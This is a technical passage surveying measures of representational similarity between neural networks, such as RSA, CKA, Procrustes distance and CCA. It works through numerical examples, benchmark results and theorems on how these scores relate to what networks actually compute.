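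RSA leaves several choices open. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) defines it with Euclidean distances, while *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses cosine distances to compare models with brain activity. Cosine distances change if all the points shift together. They would also be useless for items on a line, because all points on one side of the origin have the same direction. Correlating the distances themselves instead of their ranks lowers the score in the example to 0.61. Leaving out the tables' diagonals, as the visual perception study does, also matters, because every distance there is zero by definition and including them raises the score to 0.91.

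Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products. If K and L are the tables for the two centred representations, CKA is the cosine similarity between them, treating each table as one long vector:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

With ordinary inner products, this is linear CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) also gives it as ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which is easier to calculate when there are fewer coordinates than items.

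In the example, centring moves the items to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in one system and to −3, −2, −1 and 6 in the other. Multiplying matching positions and adding the products gives 4.5 + 1 − 0.5 + 9 = 14. The same calculation gives 5 for the first system with itself and 50 for the second with itself. Linear CKA is therefore 14²/(5 × 50) = 0.784.

This is close to the RSA score only by coincidence. If the last item moves from 9 to 90, linear CKA falls to 0.62 while RSA stays at 0.783. Like RSA with Euclidean distances, linear CKA ignores rotations, shifts and changes of overall scale, but it does depend on the sizes of distances.

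Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, usually the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as the distance d between them grows. The bandwidth σ controls how much small distances count relative to large ones. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance so that rescaling a representation has no effect. Their results were similar to linear CKA's in most experiments. With σ equal to the median distance, the four items score 0.72.

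CKA also has several estimators for use with a limited number of items. The usual one is biased, which matters most when there are few items relative to the number of dimensions, because unrelated representations can then get high scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice of estimator can greatly affect the score. The choice made little difference in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), which tested whether the similarity of language models predicts the mutual information in a haiku-writing task. Linear and RBF CKA, with and without the correction for bias, gave regression coefficients between 0.133 and 0.138 on one set of texts.

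Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026) note in *The Confidence Score* that RSA is equivalent to CKA if one centres the tables and compares them by cosine similarity. With squared Euclidean distances, the result is exactly linear CKA, because centring then gives the inner products up to a constant factor, as in the eigenvalue test.

### Aligning the spaces with Procrustes and CCA

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection of one representation onto the other. Its square is

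‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Researchers often divide X and Y by their overall sizes first, so that scale doesn't matter. The squared distance is then 2 − 2c, where c = ‖XᵀY‖∗/(‖X‖ ‖Y‖) is the cosine between the two representations after alignment. For the four items, c is 14/√250 = 0.885 and the squared distance is 0.23. If the representations have different numbers of coordinates, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the distance still obeys the triangle inequality.

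A stricter version allows only a reordering of the neurons. It suits representations whose individual axes mean something. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings with an axis running from "bright" to "dark", where it would make no sense to treat rotated versions as equivalent.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows far more than rotations. It finds one direction in each space such that the items' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair of directions, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the smaller space has no directions left. The usual summary is the average of these correlations, the mean canonical correlation:

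‖QₓᵀQᵧ‖∗/p,

where Qₓ and Qᵧ are the two representations after whitening, scaled so that every column has length 1, and p is the smaller number of dimensions. Centring and rescaling make this score, which Nielsen and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, invariant to every invertible linear map. If both spaces have p dimensions, it equals the Procrustes cosine c after whitening.

CCA counts directions with little variance as much as the others, so its users have to decide how to treat them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) warns that random noise can produce spuriously high correlations and keeps only the largest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the items vary most. A variant called SVCCA does the same. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. These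 changes also affect the invariances. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map leaves the retained directions the same, and PWCCA, as Kornblith and colleagues define it, isn't even invariant to rotation.

### Comparing neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores everything except who is near whom. For each item i, we find its k nearest neighbours in each representation, Nₖ(i) and N′ₖ(i), count the items in both sets and divide by k. The score is the average over all n items:

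(1/n) Σ |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k.

Jaccard similarity is closely related but divides by the number of distinct items across both sets instead of by k. Both scores depend on k and on the distance used to find the neighbours. With Euclidean distance, rotating, shifting or rescaling a representation does not affect either score, and neither does any other change that leaves each item's k nearest neighbours the same.

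For the four items and k = 2, only the third item's neighbours change. In the first system, its two nearest items are the second and fourth, and in the other they are the second and first. The score is (1 + 1 + ½ + 1)/4 = 0.875. Even guessing would give 0.67 on average, because each item has only three others to choose from.

A second example helps show how the measures differ. Four items are at the corners of a square, and we stretch the square to three times its width.

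| Measure | Last item moved from 3 to 9 | Square stretched to three times its width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| RSA (Spearman, Euclidean) | 0.783 | 0.866 |
| Procrustes cosine c | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.885 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.875 | 1 |

Linear CKA is almost the same in both cases, although one item moved in the first and all four moved in the second. A CKA of 0.78 therefore doesn't indicate the kind of difference. CCA gives the stretched square a perfect score because stretching is an invertible linear map.

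### The dispute over invariance

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore such stretches. Klabunde and colleagues trace the case for ignoring them to Raghu and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a following linear layer could undo any invertible linear map, leaving the network's output unchanged. The difference between the original and transformed representations then seems irrelevant.

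Kornblith and colleagues prove in reply that if a measure is unchanged by every invertible linear map, and a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are items, the measure gives the same score whatever the representation contains. The proof uses the fact, described earlier for language models, that a linear map can turn any set of independent vectors into any other such set of the same size. With 1,000 photographs and 3,072 dimensions, the mean canonical correlation between a trained network's representation and random numbers would be 1.

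Using more items avoids this problem, but the number needed can be impractical. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of image networks have more neurons than there are images in the training set. Williams and colleagues found that measures allowing more flexible alignments need more items before their scores stabilize.

Kornblith and colleagues also object to CCA for a reason that adding more items would not fix. Gradient descent is sensitive to stretching because it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points had similar largest principal components, so the scale of a direction seems to reflect something that training produces consistently. CCA ignores scale, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

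They therefore recommend ignoring rotations and changes of overall scale, but not other linear maps. Also ignoring the scale of each axis would mean ignoring every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. Williams and colleagues offer a different compromise, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far to whiten the representations before aligning them.

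Researchers who study identifiability start from the model's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues require a dissimilarity to be zero whenever two models are linearly equivalent, because equivalent models assign the same probability to every output. They also consider the mean canonical correlation too lenient. It compares the embeddings and the unembeddings separately, so both can match perfectly even if the models make different predictions.

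Their alternative uses the unembeddings to construct the linear map that should relate the two models' embeddings, then measures how far the embeddings depart from it. For models that meet the theorem's conditions, the result is zero only if the two models make the same predictions. The two measures can differ considerably in practice. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, two kinds of student network had almost the same mean canonical correlation with their teacher, 0.767 and 0.763, but their dissimilarities on the new measure were 4.56 and 0.66.

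In an example from Muttenthaler and colleagues, one system uses 99 per cent of its neurons for signal A and 1 per cent for signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression scores them as identical, while RSA scores them as very dissimilar. If all the neurons vary equally and the signals are uncorrelated, the mean canonical correlation is 1 and linear CKA is 0.02. Both scores are correct, because the systems contain the same information, but two items that differ only in A are far apart in one system and close together in the other.

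The identifiability theorem establishes which representations can give the same predictions, while Kornblith and colleagues describe which of these training tends to produce. Someone who wants to know whether two models contain the same linearly readable information should use a measure that ignores invertible linear maps, and compare the models on many more items than there are dimensions. Such a measure is unsuitable for interpreting distances, because the maps it ignores can reorder them completely. A high CKA between separately trained models is evidence that training produced similar distances in them, although the models could have made the same predictions with different distances.

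### Clustering models by similarity

The triangle inequality matters when researchers compare hundreds of models and sort them into groups, because clustering relies on the idea that two models close to a third can't be far from each other. It makes no difference when they compare only two models.

Many similarity scores are cosines, and people often turn them into distances by subtracting them from 1. As with embeddings, the resulting distances can violate the triangle inequality. If models A and C each have a similarity of 0.95 with model B, each is 0.05 from B, but they can be 0.195 from each other. A clustering method could put all three in one group even though the distance between A and C is almost twice the total distance of 0.1 through B.

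Williams and colleagues counted how often these measures violate the triangle inequality. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, they found violations for 14 of 1,128 pairs of regions with RSA, and for 17 with 1 − c, where c is the Procrustes cosine. In a collection of artificial networks, 1 − c produced violations for about 10 per cent of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs. The rate was higher there because violations are more likely when a collection contains many similar networks.

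As with cosine distance between embeddings, the fix is to use the angle itself. This works for the Procrustes cosine, the mean canonical correlation and linear CKA, and also for RSA, since a Spearman correlation is the cosine between two centred lists of ranks. The Procrustes distance already obeys the triangle inequality, but its square, which some papers report under the same name, does not. For the brain regions, switching from 1 − c to the angle noticeably changed the hierarchy of clusters, and the old and new trees were about 85 per cent similar.

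With a proper metric, researchers can also treat each model as a point and map the models. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to keep most distances between networks nearly intact, but two dimensions distorted them badly. Two-dimensional maps of models therefore need the same caution as two-dimensional maps of words.

### Testing measures on known differences

To determine which measure works best on real networks, researchers need pairs of representations that they already know to be similar or different, because arguments about invariance can't settle the question. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't.

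The first test compared BERT models that differed only in their random pretraining seed. Layer 7 of one model should resemble layer 7 of another more than it resembles distant layers of its own model. PWCCA failed this test because, by its measure, the two seventh layers were farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same model. CKA could distinguish the matching layer from layers 4 and 10. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

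Ding and colleagues then deleted principal components from a layer, starting with those that had the least variance. They recorded when the distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the usual distance between models with different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where the probe was 80 per cent accurate before any deletions and guessing gives 50 per cent.

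| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeded the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore did not detect the loss of most of the information used by the probe. Linear CKA squares the variances, so it depends mostly on the few largest principal components. If λ is the variance along each component, linear CKA between the original and the reduced representation is √(Σλ² over the kept components / Σλ² over all of them). The Procrustes cosine has λ in place of λ². Suppose 10 components have a variance of 10 and 90 have a variance of 1. Deleting the 90 small components removes 47 per cent of the total variance and lowers the Procrustes cosine to 0.73, but CKA is still 0.96. A concept represented in the smaller components can disappear with little effect on CKA.

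Their larger benchmark has 30,480 examples and scores each measure by how well its distances predict differences in accuracy, either of linear probes or of the whole model on unusual data. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, and the results confirmed the weaknesses of CKA and CCA. In the hardest setting, where BERT models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, no measure predicted accuracy on unusual data significantly better than chance.

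*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) broadened the comparison to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether a measure predicts differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three use groups of networks trained with partly random labels, with artificial clues that give away the right answer (shortcuts), or with different amounts of data augmentation. A good measure should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether layers farther apart in one network get lower similarity scores.

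The table shows some results for BERT and for ResNet18, an image network. The scores for output differences are Spearman correlations. For the other two tests, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

| Measure | Output differences: BERT / ResNet18 | Random labels: BERT / ResNet18 | Shortcuts: BERT / ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 |
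| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 |
| Jaccard (neighbours) | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |

No measure ranked first for all three types of data. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose, ranked first for images. The Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, while RSA did not stand out. The results also depended on how the representations were prepared. Scaling them to the same size before computing the Procrustes distance lowered its score on BERT's random-label test from 0.86 to 0.49, which suggests that overall size carried information about the training.

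The measures predicted accuracy differences weakly in every case. In the three examples that Klabunde and colleagues print in full, no measure's correlation with those differences was above 0.42. This may be partly because the test compared ten networks that differed only in their random seed, so their accuracies were similar and there was little difference to predict.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, improved on some of these results by combining several layers of each network before comparing the networks. Their method turns each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk among the items, then multiplies the tables. The correlation with output differences in SmolLM2, a language model, rose to 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the best existing measure. On one task in Ding and colleagues' hardest setting, a multi-layer version of CKA reached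 a rank correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the Procrustes distance.

Khandaita and Gerken used layers from across the network to predict accuracy and only the deepest layers to predict outputs. The standard measures compared a single layer, so part of the gain may come from the choice of layers. Combining layers did not help on ResNet18, where the multi-layer version of CKA scored 0.17 for accuracy differences and ordinary CKA scored 0.36. Khandaita and Gerken acknowledge that their measures don't do well in every case either. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that the selection of items affected its results more than the measure did, so the measure may not be the most important choice.

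### Matching the measure to the claim

These benchmarks test whether a score reflects differences in training or behaviour. Interpreting distances requires a narrower test of whether two systems agree on the proportions between distances, on their order, or on which items are nearest neighbours. Perfect agreement on proportions guarantees the same order, and the same order guarantees the same neighbours, but near-perfect agreement does not provide these guarantees. For example, if a model has a few tight, well-separated clusters, shuffling the items within each cluster barely changes CKA but can change most of the nearest neighbours.

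A low CKA doesn't rule out useful neighbours either. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt describe eight items in two classes, with two separate pairs in each class. Every item's nearest neighbour is in its own class, so a classifier based on these similarities makes no mistakes. Yet the CKA between these similarities and an ideal table, in which all members of a class are equally similar, is only 0.58, and it approaches zero as the number of pairs grows.

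The form of the target also limits the choice. A taxonomy usually provides a table of distances without coordinates, which RSA can use directly but Procrustes can't. If the target consists only of people's similarity rankings, only measures of order or neighbours make sense. CCA and linear regression support none of the three claims, because they can give a perfect score even when the distances don't match.

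| Claim | Suitable measures | What a perfect score establishes for the tested items |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional distances | Procrustes distance after centring and scaling to equal size, or linear CKA, with distortion to find the worst pairs | All Euclidean distances agree up to one common scale |
| Right order | RSA with a rank correlation, using the distance that the claim is about | All pairs of items have the same ranking by distance |
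| Right neighbours | Mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k chosen to suit the use | Every item has the same k nearest neighbours |

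## Checking the score against what the networks do

The measures in the last section compare how two networks arrange their items. The scores are not a safe basis for judging whether the networks work in the same way, though people often use them for this. Networks that make the same predictions can arrange their items differently, as the theorem on KL divergence showed for the last layer, and networks with similar arrangements can do different things. Researchers use "function" to mean the outputs a network gives for its inputs. For a single layer, the nearest equivalent is what a simple readout, such as a linear classifier, can recover from it.

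### How one distant item lowers the score

Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and only the second moves away, at a right angle to the line. If the network's next layer gives no weight to the new direction, it computes exactly what it did before.

| Distance moved | Linear CKA with the original | RSA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
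| Without limit | 0.067 | 0.03 |

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a formula for the last CKA value. It covers any set of items, any part of the set that moves away together, and any direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √D.

- **ρ is the share of items that stay put.** Here it is 3/4, so the first factor is 3.
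- **m is the average position of the items that stay**, measured from the average of the whole set, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the items. The three items that stay are at −1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 after centring, so m is 1/6. The average squared length is 5/4, which makes the second factor 1/45.
- **D is the participation ratio**, an estimate of how many dimensions the items really use. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. It equals 1 for items on a line, and it equals the full number of dimensions if all directions vary equally.

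The product is 3 × 1/45 × 1 = 1/15, or 0.067.

The proof works because the long move outweighs all the other differences between items. The altered copy's table of inner products ends up showing only which items moved, so CKA compares the original table with one that splits the items into moved and unmoved. The second item was close to the middle, so separating it from the rest produces an arrangement very different from the original. If the last item had moved instead, the limit would have been 0.6, because that item was already at one end.

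With many items, the limit for a single outlier can be tiny. For 10,000 items with a participation ratio of 25, moving one item of typical length gives a limit of about 0.0005. The item has to go a long way, though. At 100 times the typical length, CKA would still be about 0.2. Only 2 in every 10,000 distances involve that item, so RSA with ranks would hardly change, and neither would the nearest neighbours of most items. (RSA did badly in the small example because three of the six distances involved the item that moved.)

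An outlier can also raise the score. If the same item is far from the rest in both representations, it dominates both tables, and CKA is high however the other items are arranged. Davari and colleagues cite later work on large image networks showing that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between many of the later layers.

### Changing CKA while keeping the accuracy

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem by drawing 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and 10,000 more from a second cube whose centre was 1.1 away. They then moved the second cube in a random direction. The distances within each cube stayed the same, and a linear classifier could still separate the two, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11 for linear CKA. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, unless the bandwidth was so narrow that the score depended almost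 entirely on the closest points.

They describe the move as preserving local geometry, which is only partly right. Two points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so a gap of 1.1 between the centres barely separates the two sets of points. Many of a point's nearest neighbours are therefore in the other cube at first, and moving the cubes apart changes those neighbours. The move does preserve the ability to tell the cubes apart.

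The same thing happened in the last hidden layer of a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When the representations of one class of photographs were moved in a direction that crossed no class boundaries, CKA with the original quickly fell to zero, although a single linear classifier was more than 90 per cent accurate on both versions.

Davari and colleagues had made these moves by hand, and they next asked whether training could produce them. They retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier to reproduce its original outputs while matching a CKA map of their choice. A CKA map is a table of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers use such maps to describe how different kinds of networks process images.

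| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Researchers could make a network's CKA map resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot while the network kept an accuracy of at least 85.3 per cent. In another experiment, they made wide networks produce the CKA maps of a narrow one, which removed the pattern that earlier researchers had treated as typical of wide networks.

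Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks function the same way, because they can make the same number of mistakes on different images. But the retraining rewarded the network for copying the original outputs, and average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs also stayed within half a percentage point of the original 66.0 per cent. A plot of the last hidden layer of one retrained network showed that a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. This is the trick used in the theorem, and training arrived at it without anyone specifying it.

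Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA alongside other measures. They acknowledge that the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. They are most concerned about models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections.

If CKA is used to test whether distances are proportional, it should fall when an item moves away, because that item's distances to all the others have changed. But the drop alone doesn't show that the network now does something different.

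### High scores without the same function

The simplest example of the opposite error, a high score for networks that behave differently, requires no experiment. Two networks can have identical hidden layers but different output weights, so that one sorts animals by size and the other by habitat. Every measure would still give their hidden layers a perfect score.

Davari and colleagues found a less obvious case by comparing three networks with the same architecture. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10 and another on the same photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise. They left the third with its random starting weights. The early layers of the normal network had a high CKA with those of the other two. But the filters (the small patterns that a layer detects) looked completely different, and linear classifiers trained on the early layers differed in accuracy. So a high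 CKA did not show that the memorising or untrained network had equally useful features. Ding and colleagues' deletion test, described in the last section, revealed the same weakness within one network.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, took this further by leaving out the network. They started with random numbers and adjusted them until the numbers' similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to the maximum. At each stage, they tested whether a linear decoder could recover from the numbers what the monkey was doing or seeing, such as whether it had to attend to colour or motion.

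On one of the five sets of recordings, the numbers reached a CKA near 1, but the decoder recovered less about the task from them than from the real recordings. Linear regression without safeguards against overfitting had the same problem, probably because the brain represents the task partly in directions with little variance, which both measures tend to miss. The Procrustes score captured such directions much earlier.

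They also looked for the score at which a decoder could recover about 90 per cent of the task information, which they counted as good. On one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For a Procrustes score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the required score was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. A rule such as "above 0.8 means similar" therefore has no general basis. Numbers optimised to raise a similarity score are not typical of networks trained to do a task, so these experiments show that a high score can mislead but not how often it does.

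Evidence from ordinary models suggests that the gap also occurs outside contrived cases. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight pretrained vision models by training probes to predict physical measurements from their features. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had almost no correlation (0.03) with the difference in the probes' accuracy.

| Pair | CKA | Difference in variance explained |
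|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | 0.881 | 0.033 |
| SigLIP 2 and CLIP | 0.412 | 0.008 |

The pair with the lower CKA was closer in accuracy. However, all the models in the main group explained about 55 per cent of the variance, so there was little difference to predict. A probe also reduces thousands of coordinates to a few numbers, and very different representations can easily produce similar numbers.

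A stricter definition of similarity does guarantee shared function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by the task of reconstructing the input. Two representations that are similar for that task must also be similar for any easier task whose answer the input determines. Similarity on an easier task doesn't guarantee similarity for reconstruction, because two models can each keep what the easier task needs and discard different details. The guarantee doesn't extend to scores based on distances, because the definition concerns what one can extract from a representation.

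### Two codes for one ring

In the examples so far, someone stretched, moved or optimised a representation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a case that arises from a much smaller change. Suppose the inputs are compass directions, and four neurons have preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The whole set of preferred directions can be rotated without changing the spacing, so they might be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees in one network and 45, 135, 225 and 315 in another.

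A linear readout can recover the input perfectly from either network by multiplying each neuron's activity by a vector in that neuron's preferred direction and adding the results.

- With an offset of 0, the first neuron's activity is 0.87 and the second's is 0.5. The sum is 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0.87, 0.5), which is the input.
- With an offset of 45 degrees, the first neuron's activity is 0.97 and the fourth's is 0.26. The sum is 0.97 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.26 × (0.71, −0.71), which is again (0.87, 0.5).

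The two networks represent inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees differently. With an offset of 0, each input activates one neuron fully and no others, so the inner product of any two inputs is 0. With an offset of 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons at 0.71, and inputs 90 degrees apart share one of them.

| | Offset 0° | Offset 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product, inputs 90° apart | 0 | 0.5 |
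| Inner product, inputs 180° apart | 0 | 0 |
| Distance, inputs 90° apart | 1.41 | 1 |
| Distance, inputs 180° apart | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Shape of the four points | Regular tetrahedron | Square |

Linear CKA between the two codes is 2/√6, or about 0.82. RSA is undefined because all the distances in the first code are equal, and a correlation requires both sets of distances to vary. Rotating, shifting and rescaling a tetrahedron cannot turn it into a square, so a measure that ignores only those changes will always register a difference.

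The four inputs form a square on the ring. The second network's distances between them are exactly proportional to the true distances, while in the first network opposite inputs are as far apart as adjacent ones. Yet both networks contain the same information about direction. Someone who tested only the first network on these four inputs would wrongly conclude that it had not learned the ring.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct one handwritten Japanese character at 180 different rotations. They used each network's neurons to estimate its offset. CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference between their offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91), but a network's reconstruction error had no clear relation to its offset (a correlation of 0.03). Training alone had therefore produced networks that reconstructed the character equally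 well but had different similarity scores.

The effect shrinks quickly with more neurons, as long as each neuron responds to half the ring. The cosine similarity between two inputs can vary by up to (2/n) × tan(180°/n), where n is the number of neurons and a multiple of four. This is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. The effect can still matter in large networks, because neurons that respond to narrower ranges bring it back and training can reduce the number of neurons that matter. In some runs with 15 neurons, noisy training lined them up in four directions, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that CKA changed with the rotation of the input in three standard image models, though they point out that this doesn't establish that those representations are functionally equivalent.

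They add that sensitivity to the offset is not always a fault. Suppose a later layer has to put the inputs at 0 and 180 degrees in one group and those at 90 and 270 in another. With an offset of 0, a linear classifier can do this by adding the activities of the first and third neurons and subtracting the other two. With an offset of 45 degrees, it can't, because the members of each group are at opposite corners of a square and no straight cut separates the two groups. The difference in geometry therefore affects what a linear readout can do when a task singles out particular directions, and the two networks are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike.

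### When a task does determine the geometry

Separately trained networks often have similar representations, which would be hard to explain if function never constrained geometry. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out these constraints exactly for a network with two linear layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden representation, and the second multiplies that by W₂ to give the output, so the output depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁.

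They used a task in which the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. Among the solutions with the lowest possible error, they found one whose hidden points form the outline of an elephant. Its similarity table has plenty of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy. Two extra requirements each force a unique table:

- If the hidden activity and the output weights are together as small as possible, the similarities follow the hierarchy.
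- If the weights in both layers are together as small as possible, the similarities mix the hierarchy with the similarities among the raw inputs.

Braun and colleagues then asked what might lead a network to such a solution. They found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights is enough, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs is not. To see why, consider a network with two layers and one weight in each. Weights of 1 and 1 compute the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1, since both products are 1. But if we add a little random noise to each weight, the variance of the output error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Networks that must tolerate such noise have far less freedom in how they arrange their items. The proofs cover linear networks, and simulations with nonlinear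 networks agreed with them.

Two networks that share more geometry than their common task requires may also share a practical advantage such as robustness. A network can also learn a taxonomy perfectly without the taxonomy appearing in a hidden layer's distances.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) make a more optimistic argument for nonlinear networks. They reason that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two networks that solve a hard enough task must resemble each other. They measure hardness for each layer as m, the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs to solve the task.

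1. Suppose a linear map (plus a shift) relates the two networks at two neighbouring layers. If the earlier layer has d units, at least m/d of them then match units in the other network one to one, apart from scale.
2. Suppose also that both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others. A linear match at the final layer is then enough, and the match carries back through the earlier layers one at a time.
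3. The second result can fail for some exceptional settings of the weights, but these have probability zero if one picks weights at random.

Even a perfect match of this kind does not guarantee a high CKA, as Yamins and Nayebi prove with an example. One network has M copies of one unit and a single copy of another, while the second network has a single copy of the first unit and M copies of the other. Each network divides a unit's output weight among its copies, so both compute the same function. If the two units' activities are uncorrelated and vary equally, linear CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.8 for M = 2 and 0.20 for M = 10, and tends to zero as M grows. (The case M = 99 is the last section's example of signals A and B.) Minimal networks have no such copies, but rescaling individual units can also lower CKA without changing the function. CKA is guaranteed to be 1 only after one merges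 the copies and puts the units on a common scale.

If linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and a change of scale must map one representation closely onto the other, whereas Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA by itself "proves little". But the CKA required for this guarantee can be very high. For two layers of 512 units with a participation ratio of 20, their general bound requires a CKA of about 0.9999 to guarantee that the map explains 90 per cent of the variance. The theorem is therefore consistent with the cases above in which CKA was high but task information was missing.

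How far the theory applies to real networks depends on whether they are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional settings. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions open. They argue that larger language models keep improving, which suggests, though only indirectly, that the extra units are useful. They also have to explain a 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues, in which RSA and CKA tracked networks' behaviour better than linear regression did. They attribute this result to the inclusion of untrained networks, which had not solved any hard task. Training changes both geometry and behaviour, so measures sensitive to geometry will track behaviour well in such a mixture. They predict the opposite ranking among networks that all perform well, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

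### Adding a second test

Since neither a high nor a low score settles the question, anyone drawing conclusions about function should measure function as well. Comparing the networks' decisions image by image is better than comparing their overall accuracy, which is only a crude start. Two classifiers that each choose between two classes with 90 per cent accuracy may agree on every image or on only 80 per cent of them, depending on how many errors they share.

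Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, offer a way to do this from the representations themselves.

1. Choose two classes, such as cars and boats, and reduce both representations to the same number of dimensions. Qian and colleagues used 25 principal components.
2. In each representation, find the direction that best separates the two classes.
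3. Record how far along this direction each image is. An image near the middle is one that the system would find hard to classify.
4. Correlate the two systems' positions over images of the same class, then average over all classes and pairs. Working within a class prevents the obvious difference between cars and boats from inflating the result.
5. Correct for measurement noise by splitting each system's neurons into two halves and checking how well the halves agree.

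They applied this to 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, using recordings from two monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, while the correlation between monkeys and networks averaged 0.29. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet correlated less with the monkeys. Training networks to resist deliberately misleading images made them more like each other in this respect, but not more like the monkeys.

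The method assumes that the rest of the system uses the best linear readout of the representation. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, so the "decisions" are ones the recorded neurons would support, not choices the animals made. Two monkeys also provide limited evidence of how much brains normally agree. For artificial networks, researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing the networks' actual outputs. They can also test whether two models share a concept by training the readout on that concept. This may detect features that barely affect the distances.

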